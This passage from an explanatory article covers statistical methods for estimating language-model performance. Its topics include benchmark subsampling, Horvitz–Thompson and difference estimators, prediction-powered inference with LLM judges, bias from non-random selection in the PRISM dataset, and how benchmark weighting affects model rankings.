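That relation no longer held for stronger models. With 50 questions, the regression's error was about three times that of the plain average, and using 200 questions barely reduced it, as expected if the error came mostly from bias. No earlier method consistently beat the plain average. The corrected average in the last row, which Zhang and colleagues introduced to this problem, beat it on 18 of the 19 benchmarks with 50 questions but had almost no advantage with 200.

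Zhang and colleagues' second test is severe because it leaves a gap in ability between the earlier models and the new ones. Polo and colleagues' newest models were probably closer to the earlier ones. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) also found that the corrected average did best on stronger models, followed by the plain average. But both did much worse than other methods when the new models were similar to the earlier ones, which was the paper's main focus. The choice of method therefore depends on how much the new model is likely to differ from the earlier ones, which an evaluator may not know before testing it.

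Zhang and colleagues also conclude that no method beats a plain average of twice as many random questions. Their averaged results support this for stronger models but not for similar ones, where the regression had an error of 2.9 points on 50 questions and the plain average had an error of 3.3 points on 100.

A score estimated from a random subset is unbiased over all possible draws, but a team usually draws one subset and reuses it for every model. *HoloCosm* (2026) repeated the draw ten times on each of three benchmarks and found that some subsets were much better than others. *Random Is Almost Enough?* (2026) isolates the error that all models share because the subset is easier or harder than the full benchmark. This error cancels when models are compared on the same subset, but remains in their individual scores.

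### Ranking models of similar accuracy

Small errors in individual scores can still put two models with similar scores in the wrong order. Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025), in *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, measured how far apart two models' scores on the full benchmark must be for a subset to rank them correctly at least 80% of the time. They used results from several hundred models on each of four benchmarks.

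With ten random questions from MMLU, models had to be 20 points apart to be ranked reliably, compared with 12.5 points when tinyBenchmarks' clustering step chose the ten questions. Anchor Points, a method that groups questions by how confident earlier models were in the right answer, did best on very small subsets. But no method could reliably rank models less than 3 points apart on MMLU or 3.5 points apart on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of about 12,000 questions.

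The advantage of deliberately chosen questions disappeared as the subsets grew. At about 250 questions, every method could reliably rank models 2 points apart, and random selection did about as well as the other methods. At 1,000 questions, Anchor Points became the worst method. Yauney and colleagues suspect that its clusters were too uneven. On MMLU-Pro, 47% of the clusters contained a single question and the largest 10% of clusters contained half of all the questions, so a few anchors each represented very many questions.

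Developers often need to compare models with similar scores. Yauney and colleagues compared 32 8-billion-parameter models on MMLU-Pro. Just over half of the pairs were within 5 points, too close to rank reliably with any subset of 25 questions. With 1,000 questions, most methods could reliably rank models 2 points apart, but 21% of the pairs were closer than that.

### Unequal chances of selection

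An evaluator may want to grade a larger share of the conversations that users complained about than of the others. The *Horvitz–Thompson estimator*, which Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson published in 1952, is the general formula for weighting cases with known but unequal chances of selection. Let yⱼ be the grade of case j, πⱼ its chance of selection and N the number of cases in the population. The estimate of the population's average is

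(1/N) · Σ yⱼ/πⱼ

where the sum runs over the sampled cases. Each case contributes yⱼ/πⱼ with probability πⱼ and nothing otherwise, so its expected contribution is yⱼ. The estimate is therefore unbiased, provided that every πⱼ is greater than zero.

Suppose a company's chatbot had 1,000 conversations, and users flagged 100 of them. The company samples half of the flagged conversations and a tenth of the others, and people grade each sampled conversation as a success or a failure. A language model has also graded all 1,000.

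| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 100 | 900 |
| Conversations that people graded | 50 | 90 |
| Successes according to people, in the sample | 10 | 81 |
| Successes according to the judge, in the sample | 30 | 85 |
| Successes according to the judge, in all conversations | 60 | 870 |

People counted 91 successes among 140 graded conversations, or 65%. This is too low because the sample has far too many flagged conversations. The Horvitz–Thompson estimate is

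(10/0.5 + 81/0.1) / 1,000 = 830/1,000 = 83%

### Adding a judge's predictions

The judge's grades cover every conversation, but the judge is too generous. The *difference estimator* of survey statistics uses people's grades to correct it. Write ŷⱼ for the judge's grade. The estimate is the judge's average over the whole population, plus a Horvitz–Thompson estimate of the average difference between people's grades and the judge's:

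(1/N) · Σ_all ŷⱼ + (1/N) · Σ_sample (yⱼ − ŷⱼ)/πⱼ

In the example, the judge's average is 930/1,000, or 93%. In the sample, people counted 20 fewer successes than the judge among the flagged conversations and 4 fewer among the others. The correction is (−20/0.5 − 4/0.1)/1,000, or −8 points, so the estimate is 85%.

This is 2 points higher than the Horvitz–Thompson estimate. If the company had estimated the judge's average from the sampled conversations, it would have got 91% instead of 93%. The judge therefore rated the sampled conversations slightly lower than the rest, and the difference estimator corrects for this.

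Machine-learning researchers call the same method *prediction-powered inference* (PPI). Zhang and colleagues' corrected average has the same form, with predictions based on earlier models' answers to each question. Unlike the regression, it compares these predictions with the new model's real answers on a random sample and subtracts the average error, so it still worked when the new model was much stronger than the earlier ones.

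*Calibeating Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) calls estimators of this kind "safe" because poor predictions do not bias them. Poor predictions can still make the estimate less precise, because its variance depends on the differences yⱼ − ŷⱼ instead of the grades themselves. If the predictions vary as much as the grades and have a correlation of r with them, the variance of the differences is 2(1 − r) times the variance of the grades, so the predictions help only if r is above 0.5.

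In *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, Kawano, Li and Parker (2026) estimated the accuracy of phi-4, a Microsoft model, on 34 types of task from a tenth of the questions. Without predictions, the typical error was 8.2 points per type. Using a small mathematical model's right and wrong answers as predictions raised the error to 10.6 points, because their correlation with phi-4's results was only 0.31. The error fell to 7.4 points when they instead used the share of earlier models that had solved each question, which had a correlation of 0.61.

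Multiplying the predictions by a number λ estimated from the sample prevents most of the harm. Survey statisticians call the result the *generalized regression estimator*. Its error with the weak predictions was 8.0 points. Under simple random sampling, the best λ leaves 1 − r² of the original variance, where r is the correlation between the predictions and people's grades. Using a judge whose scores correlate at 0.4 with those grades therefore reduces the variance by only 16%.

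### Too many rejected responses in PRISM

All these estimators need the true chances of selection. Kawano and colleagues tested what happens without them on PRISM, a public dataset in which 1,500 people talked to 21 language models and rated 68,371 responses from 1 to 100. At each turn, participants saw several responses, rated them all and chose one. The chosen responses averaged 81.7 and the rejected ones 54.1.

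The researchers drew 100 samples at each of several sizes, with a chosen response 0.54 times as likely to be sampled as a rejected one. They calculated averages and 95% intervals as if all responses had been equally likely to be sampled. The estimated averages were too low, and the bias persisted as the samples grew. The intervals contained the true averages much less than 95% of the time.

By a rough calculation from the sampling rule, participants chose about 40% of all responses, which puts the average rating at about 65. In the biased samples, participants chose only about 26% of the responses, so the expected average is about 61.4, or 3.7 points too low.

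Kawano and colleagues estimated a separate average for each of 63 combinations of language model and conversation type. In properly random samples, the typical error for one combination was 2.5 points with a tenth of the responses and 1.7 points with a fifth. If every combination had a bias of 3.7 points, a 95% interval would contain the true average about 70% of the time with the smaller sample and about 40% of the time with the larger one.

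The sample contained 5% of the responses, and the correlation between being in the sample and the rating (the data defect correlation) was only about 0.03. By the formula Meng derived for surveys, even this seemingly negligible correlation makes the 3,400 sampled ratings about as accurate for estimating the overall average as 63 randomly sampled ones.

### Why predictions do not remove the bias

The difference estimator adds the average difference between people's ratings and the judge's scores in the sample to the judge's average score. If the sample is biased, this correction can be biased too.

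In PRISM, the judge was a small language model that read each conversation and predicted the participant's rating. On average, it scored chosen responses only about 5 points higher than rejected ones, while participants rated them about 28 points higher, so it underrated chosen responses relative to rejected ones by about 23 points. A sample with too few chosen responses contains too few of these underratings, so the correction is too low. By the same rough calculation as before, prediction-powered inference would reduce the bias only from 3.7 points to about 3.

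Grading more responses would give a more precise estimate of the wrong correction. A more accurate judge would not necessarily reduce the bias, which disappears if the judge's errors are unrelated to which cases were selected. The evaluator cannot check this condition because they see the errors only for cases in the sample.

The bias in PRISM is easy to correct because Kawano and colleagues set the selection probabilities themselves. Dividing each rating by the response's actual probability of selection, as the Horvitz–Thompson estimator does, would remove the bias. An evaluator who receives cases through some other process usually doesn't know these probabilities, so can't make this correction.

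### Complaints and flags

In deployed systems, conversations often reach a human grader because a user complained, software flagged them or a reviewer took an interest. Each conversation's chance of selection is then unknown, and for some it may be zero. For example, a user who believes a chatbot's confident but false answer has no reason to complain. If such conversations never enter the sample, weighting cannot correct for their absence.

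A change in the number of complaints is also hard to interpret. Suppose 10% of a chatbot's conversations fail and users report one failure in five, so complaints make up 2% of conversations. An update then cuts failures to 8% but adds a visible complaint button, and users report half of the failures. The complaint rate doubles to 4% even though fewer conversations fail.

Complaints are still useful for finding faults to fix. They can also make a random sample more efficient. In the example of the 1,000 conversations, the company graded half of the flagged conversations and a tenth of the others. It needs the 90 graded conversations without a flag for its estimate because they show how often the chatbot fails when nobody complains. Kawano and colleagues recommend combining flagged cases with a probability sample for the same reason.

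For example, the image-sharing service Pinterest uses a daily random sample to estimate how much of its content breaks its rules. Measuring rare violations requires large samples or several weeks of data. If one item in 1,000 breaks a rule, a random sample of 1,000 items contains only one violation on average.

Estimates can also be too imprecise when a company wants separate results for many kinds of conversation. Kawano and colleagues reduce the typical error for PRISM's 63 combinations from 2.5 points to 1.5 with the same number of ratings. They use the judge's scores and facts such as the length of each response, and pull the less certain estimates towards values predicted from the other combinations, much as the Xbox poll's model did for groups with few respondents. This works well because the sample is random.

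### A perfect sample of a benchmark

Like a random split of a dataset, a random subset of MMLU supports claims only about the questions it was drawn from. Most users care little about those particular 14,000 questions, so a critic can object that estimating a model's score on them matters less than estimating how well it would answer other questions.

Andrew Bean and colleagues' 2025 review of 445 benchmarks found that 27% used convenience sampling, such as taking questions from an existing exam. Exam writers often choose numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a model's score on those questions may not carry over to calculations with larger numbers. According to *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), the review also found that only 16% of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

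An average over a benchmark also gives every prompt the same weight. Siska, Marazopoulou and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks*, tested how much equal weighting matters on four benchmarks, with 8 to 14 models on each. They drew 100,000 sets of random weights for the prompts and recalculated the scores. On three benchmarks, a model's accuracy could change by up to 10%. On ANLI, a set of 1,200 inference problems, the two best models swapped places in about half of the weightings. On the fourth benchmark, which tests summarizing news articles, the order of the models almost never changed.

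These results are weaker evidence about different uses than they seem. Random weights are unrelated to the prompts' content, so they mainly imitate chance differences between sets of prompts. The Bayesian bootstrap, a statistical method, uses the same kind of weights for that purpose. For a model that is right on 70% of 1,200 prompts, the weighted scores have a standard deviation of 1.3 points, and the highest and lowest of 100,000 such scores are typically about 11 points apart. Sampling error alone can therefore explain changes of 10 points, and the swaps on ANLI show that the two best models were practically tied.

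Another test by Siska and colleagues is more informative because it weights prompts according to real differences between them. They grouped prompts on which the models had similar results, then gave more weight to the typical prompts in each group, or to the unusual ones, or scored only one prompt per group. Some models moved by as many as five places in the rankings. Part of this movement is also noise, especially when one prompt represents a whole group.

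Differences between whole benchmarks give stronger evidence for the objection. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* compared how 53 models ranked on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety. Safety benchmarks meant to measure the same concept often ranked the models quite differently. Accuracy on BBQ, which is meant to measure social bias, agreed better with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. A perfect random sample of BBQ questions would reproduce the BBQ ranking without showing which models are least biased.

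### No single target population

Defenders of benchmarks can reply that no sample could have represented language-model use as a whole, because there is no single population to represent. One person uses a model to write programs, another to practise Spanish and a third to summarize contracts. Siska and colleagues themselves say that there is "no universally correct distribution of interest", since it depends on each user's application. Raji and colleagues had earlier made a similar point against the claim that GLUE measures language understanding in general.

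The reply is a good defence against the objection that a benchmark has the wrong mix of questions. It also means that a general-purpose score does not estimate how well a model will perform for any particular user.

Benchmark makers can help users by publishing results for each type of question, because the better model can depend on the mix, as it did with studio photographs and snapshots. Suppose model A solves 90% of mathematics problems and 60% of other tasks, while model B solves 70% and 75%. If a share m of a user's tasks is mathematics, A is better for that user when

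90m + 60(1 − m) > 70m + 75(1 − m)

which is true when m is above 43%. Users who know their own mix can therefore choose a model even though the benchmark has a different one.

This relies on the same assumption as weighting in opinion polls, that within each type, the benchmark's questions are about as hard for the models as the user's own. Which types to use is also not obvious. On ANLI, Siska and colleagues found that prompts tended to produce similar results when models had failed on them for similar reasons, such as not adding up numbers, but not when their text was similar. A breakdown by topic could miss these differences in why models fail.

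The reply is weaker for a company that has already deployed a model. Last month's conversations are a finite population, and the company can sample at random from a complete list of them. Kawano and colleagues favour this approach partly because the interval needs no assumption about a wider distribution of conversations. The interval applies only to last month, though. New users or new uses can change the average next month, and the company will need a new random sample to measure the change.
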